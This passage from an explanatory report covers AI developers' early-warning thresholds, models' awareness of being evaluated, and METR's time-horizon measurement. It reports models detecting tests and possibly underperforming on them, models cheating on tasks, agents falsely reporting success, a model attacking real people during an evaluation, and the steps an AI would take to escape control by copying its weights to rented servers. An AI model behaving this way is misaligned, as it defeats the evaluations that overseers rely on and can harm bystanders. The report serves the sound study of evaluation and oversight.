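METR's template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones has such a series. The lowest level is a *general capability threshold*, a set of scores on ordinary benchmarks for question answering, mathematics and programming. The next level consists of *pre-hazard thresholds* on cheap tests related to each danger. For biology, one suggested test is ProtocolQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols. The template gives reference scores of 79% for human experts and 73.1% for OpenAI's o1-preview model, and advises developers to set the threshold well below both.

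In terms of catastrophic risk, a model counts as safe to develop and release if it stays below all of these scores and has had no special training on chemical or biological data. If a model crosses any of them, the developer begins thorough testing against the *hazardous capability thresholds*, which describe the dangerous abilities themselves. These tests can use prerequisite tasks, chosen so that an AI unable to do them "very likely lacks the capability". The words "very likely" make this weaker than a strict "but for" claim.

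The template also covers the time between tests. Before scaling up a leading model, the developer writes a *safety case*, a structured argument that the next round of training will not cross a hazardous threshold without the necessary safeguards. A third party must approve the safety case. The developer also publishes the scores below which it is confident that a model lacks the hazardous capability, and the scores it would expect from a model that has it. Outsiders can inspect the gap between the two, which is the safety margin.

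However, METR leaves most of the thresholds blank and describes its benchmarks as examples. The reference scores come from 2024 models, so a developer adopting the template in late 2026 would need harder tests. To set a threshold, the developer would also need evidence that a model with a given ProtocolQA score is still far enough from being able to help build a biological weapon.

The Frontier Model Forum uses "leading indicators" to mean something closer to a general warning. During training, developers track benchmark scores and perplexity, a measure of prediction error calculated from the loss, and look for breaks from the pattern of earlier models. If the improvement is small and expected, they can keep to a standard testing schedule. If there is a large jump in a risky area, they should investigate immediately and, if further tests confirm the concern, tighten security for the rest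 of the training run. They may also need to investigate an unexpectedly low score, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

The Forum acknowledges that developers cannot yet reliably predict how a particular benchmark gain will translate into real-world abilities. Its indicators are mostly for deciding when to look more closely, which can be justified with weaker premises than a forecast needs. The report surveys what some developers do or may choose to do, and is not binding.

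Anthropic's 2023 policy set its margin at a sixfold buffer in effective compute. Nobody knows how many months that would have lasted, but the current policy allows a rough estimate. Its illustration of normal progress is a ninefold increase in effective compute a year, from three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes 9.8 months (log 6 ÷ log 9 × 12). Tests every 3 months and an assumed 6 months of preparation leave less than a month to spare. If progress is twice as fast, an 81-fold increase a year, the buffer lasts only 4.9 months and the safeguards aren't ready in time.

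In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its methods. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, and one round of testing finished three days late. Anthropic judged that none of these problems had created more than minimal risk.

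The October 2024 revision replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities. It also dropped tests specified in advance and instead required an argument that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Anthropic explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or give warnings too early. That criticism is fair, but a developer that chooses its evidence after seeing the results can more easily convince itself that a model is far from a threshold.

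A 2024 change made Anthropic's policy more like a precursor scheme. The company had treated a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but decided the level it had chosen was not dangerous enough to justify them. It kept the ability as a "checkpoint" that would prompt more tests and speed up preparations. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a separate commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had developed models at the current one.

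Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, still described it as the latest version in November. This version has no numerical buffer. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and separately analyses any model it releases that is significantly more capable than those already assessed. If it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to analyse that model too. The policy sets no lower threshold for automated research, although Anthropic notes in it that "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure" thresholds may be sensible.

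Other frameworks rely on the same idea to different degrees. Barnett and Thiergart found that Google DeepMind's 2024 framework discusses a safety buffer explicitly, while OpenAI's 2023 framework depends on one without discussing it. According to Pistillo, under the second draft of the European Union's code of practice, developers would describe the pathways by which a model could cause harm, define tiers of risk, and make best-effort estimates of when their models would reach them, for example as a range of dates. A regulator could then compare the expected lead time with the time needed for safeguards.

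Pistillo's proposed standard list of precursors would serve as "penultimate redlines", which would trigger safeguards one step before the dangerous level. The list would not lengthen the gap between a precursor and the dangerous level, so each redline would still require evidence about how quickly models move from it to that level.

### Whether anyone acts on the warning

People who receive a timely warning may still fail to act on it, because they have commercial reasons to continue or expect a competitor to build the dangerous model anyway. The Frontier Model Forum proposes separating the staff who run the tests from the people who decide, and giving a named decision-maker the authority to stop a release or a training run. Under METR's template, a developer halts frontier development if it cannot confirm within four weeks of starting its tests that its security matches the model's capabilities.

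Anthropic moved away from unconditional commitments of this kind in February 2026. It argued that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Its policy now separates the company's own plans from a more demanding list of measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic will not commit to following alone. But if it has or will soon have a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It makes a similar promise if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures.

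*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, offers a qualified defense of the change. GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow, but it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. After the change, crossing a threshold no longer leads automatically to a pause, so the effect of an early warning depends much more on the judgment of the company's leaders at the time.

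The threshold for automated research became a practical test of this in 2026. In February Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold then in force, but said ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it liked. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about risk, and it did not consider that AI might already speed up research substantially at an earlier stage.

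Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the published evidence that Anthropic had crossed it by November.

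Anthropic announced its own decision in a stock-market filing on November 10. It wrote that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Eight days earlier, it had acknowledged previously failing to identify a significant acceleration until afterward. If METR's less likely reading is right and the company met the threshold by July 15, the decision came almost four months later, which is as long as the whole testing interval in the invented example.

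The policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. Zinner argues that this matters because benchmark trends lag behind the research that produces them. A decision based on a forecast can come earlier, but it is harder for others to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models, to avoid helping other developers move faster. A government or rival company deciding whether to respond would have to rely largely on METR's conclusions and Anthropic's word.

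Some action followed. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In an essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed legislation with independent evaluators inside AI companies and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He rejected a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

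A speed limit would give every developer a longer warning, because it lowers the rate of progress in the formula. A pause in general release gives a company more time to prepare for misuse by customers, but it helps less with automated research, which takes place inside the company on models that the public may never see.

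## Situational awareness as a precursor

The early-warning argument depends on tests showing what a model can really do. Situational awareness can make such tests less reliable, because a model that recognizes a test may act differently in it than in ordinary use. Evaluators therefore have reason to measure situational awareness both because it may appear before a model becomes capable of strategic deception and because it affects how far they can trust all their other scores.

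### Three kinds of knowledge

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, define a model as situationally aware if it meets three conditions:

1. It knows in technical detail how developers train, test and release models like itself, for example as well as a human machine-learning engineer does.
2. It can recognize which of these stages it is in.
3. Its knowledge is *self-locating*, meaning that the model connects these facts to itself.

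To explain the third condition, they imagine that the actor Brad Pitt wakes up with severe amnesia and reads a newspaper story about Brad Pitt. He learns some facts about the actor, but not that he is the actor. If he reads that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine for a serious illness, he won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model could have accurate information about how developers test language models but not use it during a test, because nothing connects the information to its own situation.

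The definition's second condition only requires a model to notice differences that exist, because no model can tell a test from real use if it receives identical text in both.

Situational awareness does not require consciousness. In *AI Awareness*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) treat awareness as a measurable capacity and leave aside whether a system has experiences. When evaluators say that a model "suspects" a test, they mean that its written reasoning or internal activity refers to the possibility that it is being tested.

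### Why deception needs it, and what else deception needs

A misaligned model that set out to deceive its developers would behave well in their tests and differently after release. To do this the first time it was tested, it would have to recognize the test and have some idea of what a good result looks like. Situational awareness provides both, so it is close to necessary for this kind of deception. A model without it can still pass a safety test and cause harm later because the evaluators never tried the situation in which it misbehaves.

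Deception would require more than situational awareness. Berglund and colleagues expect the most dangerous cases to involve a model that also has misaligned goals and can make long-term plans, neither of which they tested. A model with good goals could know it is being tested and behave no differently.

A high score is therefore weak evidence of danger, and developers have reasons to want some situational awareness in their models. Fine-tuning already rewards a model for accurate statements about itself. In 2025, Google DeepMind tested the models of the time for situational awareness as a prerequisite for scheming and found no concerning level of it (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*).

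### Forecasting a precursor from its own building block

Berglund and colleagues wanted to predict when situational awareness would appear, so they looked for a simpler skill that it depends on and that improves smoothly with model size. They chose *out-of-context reasoning*, the ability to use facts from training that the current prompt doesn't mention. For example, a model might have read a paper about a safety test during pretraining. To use that knowledge when it takes the test, it has to recall the paper without a reminder.

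The researchers invented seven chatbots, each with a simple habit. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, and another chatbot replies with the opposite of an adjective. The researchers fine-tuned language models on descriptions of these habits, without any examples of the chatbots' answers. They then asked each model to respond as one of the chatbots, using 100 questions per chatbot. When asked about the weather as Pangolin, for example, the model had to reply in German, although the prompt did not mention German. The models could not write out intermediate reasoning.

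Standard fine-tuning failed when the researchers trained the largest GPT-3 model on 300 identical copies of each description. The model scored at most 6%, which they attributed to noise in the automatic scoring. They then used ChatGPT to write 300 paraphrases of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and accuracy rose to 17%.

In a harder version, the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot, so the model had to combine two facts from separate documents: the company Latent had released Pangolin, and Pangolin answers in German.

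| Fine-tuning text | Steps needed | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 2% |
| 300 copies of each description | One | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | At most 6% |
| 300 paraphrases of each description | One | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 17% |
| Paraphrases, plus documents naming the company | Two | LLaMA-1, 13 billion parameters (the best result) | 9% |

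These averages are low, but the models clearly succeeded in some cases. With one prompt, GPT-3 models answered in German on most of the two-step questions, which is hard to explain unless they had combined the documents.

The researchers also added worked examples from three extra chatbots, but without paraphrases these did not raise the score above the 2% baseline. An evaluator who had stopped after the first set-up would have concluded that GPT-3 lacked the skill, when the problem was the repetitive training text. Real pretraining data is closer to the paraphrases, since a fact usually appears there in many wordings.

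Accuracy improved with size across four GPT-3 models and two LLaMA-1 models, and the pattern held on a separate set of tasks. Part of this improvement came from ordinary skill at the tasks, because smaller models also did worse when the instructions were in the prompt. Even the smallest models learned to recite the descriptions, but they were worse at acting on them.

Two further experiments brought the set-up a little closer to real training. In one, two fictional news sources gave conflicting descriptions, and GPT-3 learned to repeat the more reliable source. It did so 92% of the time when that source had been right in 75% of the training examples. In the other, facts from earlier documents changed what a small LLaMA model learned from its rewards, which were up to 1 point for a positive film review and 10 points for writing in German. A model trained on documents about Pangolin soon wrote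 in German 88% of the time and earned about 9.2 points. A model that had not seen those documents never found the larger reward and stayed below 1 point.

### What the trend predicted

Later and larger models did turn out to be more situationally aware, as the trend suggested. But the trend could not be used to predict when, or at what size, a model would reach a worrying level. That would have required evidence linking chatbot scores to degrees of situational awareness, and in 2023 there were no strongly aware models to provide it. Berglund and colleagues said that even a score near 100% would not imply a dangerous form of the ability, and that their small, artificial training sets might have made the models look less capable than they were.

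Size was also only part of the explanation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 37 open-weight models could distinguish test conversations from real ones. It used AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test conversation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A tenfold increase in parameters added only about 0.07 to the score, while fine-tuning a model to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17. The best model reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. These models had at most 32 billion parameters, so size may matter differently among the largest systems.

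Later training may also add a kind of awareness that the chatbot experiment did not measure. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied models' reasoning about their own tests and training. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that this work showed such reasoning emerging in OpenAI's o3 during reinforcement learning that aimed only to improve its capabilities. Berglund and colleagues had left open whether pretraining or fine-tuning would matter more. Their test excluded written reasoning, which is where o3 showed this awareness, so someone who tracked only the chatbot score could have missed it.

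### How often models suspect a test

A model may be able to recognize a test without saying so unprompted. *EvalDetectBench* measures this ability. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them directly which were which. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The exact ranking is less reliable, because a poor choice of questions could lower a model's score by as much as 0.08.

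Other evaluators count how often models mention, without being asked, that they might be in a test. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. Later that year, Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had risen from 20% to 80% during training.

The trend soon reached Chinese models, which went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months, according to Chow (2026) in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, scored Kimi K2.6 at 60% for evaluation awareness, Constantin (2026) reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

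The highest figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation whose *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) drew on its tests of unreleased models. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

These figures do not rise steadily from model to model. Forkast reported that Apollo found stated awareness in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 but in only 16% from the later GPT-5.6 Sol. In about 29% of transcripts, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

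The evaluators also counted different things. According to a forum post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.2 was 43%, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic counted only cases where signals inside the network linked awareness of a test to a specific choice by the model, while UK AISI's 96% includes any case where the model considered that it might be in a test. Counting written remarks can also miss much of a model's awareness. Li and colleagues note that models that do not write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, yet do not obviously behave as if they were unaware.

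The 96% figure for Mythos 5.2 comes from tests alone, so it does not show how well the model recognizes its situation. A model that suspected a test in 96% of evaluations and 95% of ordinary conversations could barely tell them apart.

A model that correctly recognises it is in a test can still be dangerous if it misjudges what the test includes. Claude Mythos 5 made this mistake during a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, when it attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the episode in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

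Some apparent awareness is only familiarity with benchmark formats. Nayan and colleagues gave models test questions worded casually and real requests written in the style of a benchmark. On these prompts, one Gemma 2 model's AUROC for telling tests from real requests fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is practically chance, and no open model scored above 0.622.

### A precursor that distorts the other scores

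A model that recognizes a planning test and deliberately underperforms could stay below the alarm threshold, and the developer would have no obvious sign that the test had missed the ability. Running more tests may not help. If three tests of the same ability each had a 10% chance of missing it, for unrelated reasons, all three would miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if they miss it because the model recognizes tests and underperforms on all of them, all three could miss it 10% of the time.

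There is limited evidence that models do this unprompted. According to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the law firm CMS's summary of UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but the institute had not yet found them attempting it spontaneously. This finding dates from around the end of 2025, before most of the increases in test awareness described above.

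Researchers have more evidence on whether awareness changes how safely a model behaves, but it is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only 5 of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in compliance rates. Nayan and colleagues found that one small model's outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% when they presented a request as hypothetical instead of real. An increase in ambiguous answers accounted for most of the difference, and the model's compliance rate barely changed.

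Awareness can even make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behavior in OpenAI's safety tests with their behavior in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. On a test of whether agents respect warnings, the gap was between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (Gonzales, 2026).

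Hsu and Arnesen then told the models that they were being evaluated, which had no significant effect. But telling the models what the evaluation measured shifted their success rates substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. A model's belief about what a test measures seems to matter more than whether it recognizes that it is being tested.

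A small experiment on newer models fits this account. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative forum post, reports the effect of adding a line to one task saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line hinted at the objective as well as revealing the test, so the result does not contradict Hsu and Arnesen. But it suggests that a model can respond strongly to a cue that barely affected its predecessor.

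Evaluators therefore cannot correct for awareness by a fixed amount, because the size and direction of its effect differ between models. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagreed about whether better training or awareness of the tests was responsible, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). As cheema fairly complains in the post, Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 shows awareness of a test but offers little or no estimate of how much this changes its behavior.

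The tests for situational awareness are open to the same distortion. *EvalDetectBench* relies on models to answer honestly when asked whether a transcript comes from a test, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked this assumption. A low score from a weak model is fairly trustworthy, because a model needs some awareness to hide its awareness. If the score rises over several generations and then drops, evaluators cannot tell from the score alone whether the ability has weakened or newer models have stopped showing it. The fall from 43% to 16% in OpenAI's models could mean either.

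One response is to make tests more realistic. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a study from OpenAI, starts from real conversations with identifying details removed and simulates how a new model would behave in them. This follows from Berglund's second condition, since a model cannot tell testing from deployment if the two look the same. But small inconsistencies can still reveal a simulation, and a setting that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, as OpenAI acknowledged in the statement Gonzales reported.

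Researchers can also look inside the network. Nayan and colleagues could still detect from internal signals whether a prompt came from a test, with an AUROC above 0.98, after rewording had pushed the model's own answers below chance. Other teams have changed models' safety-related behavior by strengthening or suppressing such signals, which suggests that evaluators could repeat a test with the model less aware of being tested. However, outside evaluators usually cannot access the internals of the leading commercial models. The internal signals are also a poor guide to behavior. Nayan and colleagues found that only one of 15 correlations between different measures of awareness was statistically significant.

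A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines some results more than others. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model thought the situation was simulated. A high score on a capability test also keeps most of its value, provided the model did not cheat, because a model cannot get a high score by underperforming. Low scores lose the most value, and developers rely on them to decide that a target capability is still far away. Li and colleagues propose that evaluators publish a measure of test awareness with every safety result, so that readers can judge how reassuring a low score is.

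## Long-horizon planning and tool use as precursors

Like situational awareness, long-horizon planning is on Shevlane and colleagues' 2023 list but harms no one by itself. Evaluators can measure it fairly directly by giving a model longer and longer tasks and recording where it starts to fail. METR does this with software tasks to calculate its time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI progress.

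### Why long chains of action matter

An AI system that tried to keep itself running outside its developer's control would have to obtain money, rent a server, copy its weights there, start the copy and keep paying the bills. Each step depends on the one before it, as in an attack on a company network. To do either unaided, an agent must choose a sensible order of steps, notice when one has failed, and repair the damage or change the plan.

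An agent must also use tools. A language model produces only text, so other software has to turn that text into commands and send back the results. The agent needs those results to recover from errors, since it cannot detect that a command failed if it never receives the error message. Tool use is therefore about as close to a "but for" skill as any on the evaluators' lists. But nearly all leading models now have it, so it gives little warning. Evaluators learn more from how long an agent can use its tools before it makes a mistake it does not fix.

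Poor performance on long tasks is better evidence against autonomous harm than against misuse, because a person who misuses a model can supply the planning. Some harms, like the CrowdStrike outage, can also happen without a long plan.

### How small error rates compound

Suppose that a task has n steps, that the agent must get every step right, and that it gets each one right with probability p. If the steps are independent, it completes the whole task with probability p to the power n. The length of task that it completes half the time is therefore

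n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

If steps fail independently and any failure ends the task, an agent that is 99% reliable per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. Raising its reliability to 99.9% extends that length to about 693 steps.

This makes tests of single steps poor predictors of performance on long tasks. On a test of 100 separate steps, the 99% model would make about one mistake and the 99.9% model probably none, so their scores would be almost the same. The same arithmetic can make an ability seem to appear suddenly when a test credits only complete success.

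*Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests agents on 69 software projects, each with 5 to 15 steps that build on the agent's own earlier code. An attempt succeeds only if every step earns full credit. If the steps were independent, a model would need to pass 87% of them to finish half of the 5-step projects, and 95.5% to finish half of the 15-step ones. The nine leading models in the study often passed individual steps but seldom completed a whole project.

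The formula assumes that a single error ruins the task. Real agents can correct some errors, and if an agent corrects a fixed share of them, only the rest count as failures.

| Success per step | Errors corrected | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 69 | 22 |
| 99% | Half | 138 | 45 |
| 99% | 90% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.9% | None | 693 | 223 |
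| 99.9% | 90% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

An agent that corrects nine in ten of its errors can do tasks just as long as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors but corrects none. A developer could therefore greatly increase the length of tasks its models can do by training them to check their work, even if the models still made as many mistakes as before.

The independence assumption can also fail in the other direction, when one error makes others more likely. For example, a design flaw in the second step of a software project may cause problems in the ninth. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) cites research in which execution errors accumulated over long runs even though the models looked strong on short tasks. Its tasks consist of subtasks that a program checks separately, so an agent can earn partial credit without finishing.

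Agents can correct only the errors they notice. In *Multi-step SWE*, failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem on 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or locating the sources of an earthquake sequence. The agents could test their work on some cases, and a separate program then scored it on hidden ones. Scores averaged 18 points lower on the hidden cases, and the agents overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points.

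In the same study, every model that Cole and colleagues ran at several time limits scored higher with more time, which is evidence that agents use long runs productively. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, reached 54.6% on a scale where 0% is the starting solution and 100% is an estimate of what is attainable. That figure probably understates how well agents do on ordinary engineering work, because the researchers rejected tasks on which leading models already did well.

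### How METR measures a time horizon

Nobody can say objectively how many steps a task has, because one person's single step is another person's five. METR avoids this problem by measuring a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human. It introduced the idea in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The *50% time horizon* is the length of task at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. The method has four steps, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes:

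1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. If it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.
2. The model attempts each task several times, using software that gives it tools. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers look for cheating.
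3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
4. It reads off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time. METR (2026) gives it in a form equivalent to

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the model's results, and gives each task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

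For a model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1, the table compares METR's curve with the compounding formula, using human time in place of the number of steps.

| Human time for the task | METR's curve | Compounding without recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 32 hours | 6% | Less than 0.01% |

On METR's curve, the model still has a reasonable chance of completing tasks far beyond its horizon. In practice, success rates can fall even more gradually as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only a little over one hour. If the risk of failure compounded at a constant rate, the 80% horizon would be almost four hours.

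Error recovery may be part of the reason, but tasks of equal length also differ in difficulty. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every step carried the same small risk of failure, tasks of similar length would have similar success rates. The pattern suggests that GPT-5 lacked particular skills that some tasks needed, so a time horizon partly reflects which skills a model has.

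A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The comparison is with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an employee who knows the code might need far less time. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them separately.

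A model's measured time horizon depends partly on its tools. When METR moved its tests to different software in January 2026, GPT-4o's estimate on the old tasks fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software.

### The 2026 estimates and their error bars

In the same revision, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, often because the old versions were confusing or easy to cheat on.

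| Model | Earlier estimate | Estimate on the revised tasks | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so progress looked faster. The doubling time for models since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131 (interval 107 to 161), and for models since 2024 it shortened from 109 days to 89. Over the whole period from 2019 it stayed at 196 days. Doubling every 196 days means growing 3.6 times a year, while doubling every 89 days means growing about 17 times a year, so any forecast depends heavily on the starting date chosen.

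METR soon ran short of difficult tasks. The revised set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter of 2025–26, already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released in February, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

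The 12-hour estimate also depended on how METR analysed the data. It fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the publicly available tasks. When METR instead counted all of the model's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours, even though this change can only improve the model's record. This happened because occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole fitted curve, which raises its predictions for long tasks. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper and lowers the predictions. METR considered the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these decisions, often a factor of two in either direction.

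METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20 and added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates, which is a serious weakness because METR found in March that one estimate in five was wrong by more than a factor of four.

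Errors of this kind affect the time horizons more than their doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to account for uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could still be wrong if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, and the available data were not enough to tell whether they did.

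Whether a warning comes early enough depends on how fast horizons grow and how accurately they are measured. Suppose a developer sets a warning threshold at a horizon of 8 hours and considers 40 hours dangerous, a gap of 2.3 doublings. If horizons double every 7 months, models cross the gap in 16 months. Subtracting the 4 months between tests and 6 months of preparation from the earlier example leaves 6 months to spare. If horizons double every 3.6 months, models cross the gap in 8.4 months and the safeguards are 1.6 months late. At that faster rate, underestimating the horizon by a factor of 2.3 could make the safeguards another 4.3 months late without the developer knowing it.

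The same proportional increase in time horizon may be harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer that set its safety margin as a tenfold gap would get much less warning starting from 3 minutes than from 30. Fithian recommends reading the horizons alongside plots that show how well human time matches difficulty for AI.

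### Cheap tests of the underlying skills

Long tasks are expensive to use in evaluations because evaluators must design them, pay people to attempt them and run the agents. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a full evaluation. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues (2025) tried to replace long tasks with *proxy evaluations*, cheap tests used to estimate performance on a more expensive task.

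Researchers hypothesised that three skills are precursors of reliable autonomous work: persistence, dexterity and adaptability. They wrote simple tests of each skill, with problems generated by a program, and compared agents' scores with their results on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which a model must fix a single reported problem in a real software project. One test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. A test that takes about ten steps also correlated strongly with many evaluations that take hundreds.

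A correlation of 0.95 is very high, but how much it means depends on the number of models behind it. A standard approximation gives these 95% intervals for a measured correlation of 0.95:

| Number of models | Range for the true correlation |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 to 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.88 to 0.98 |

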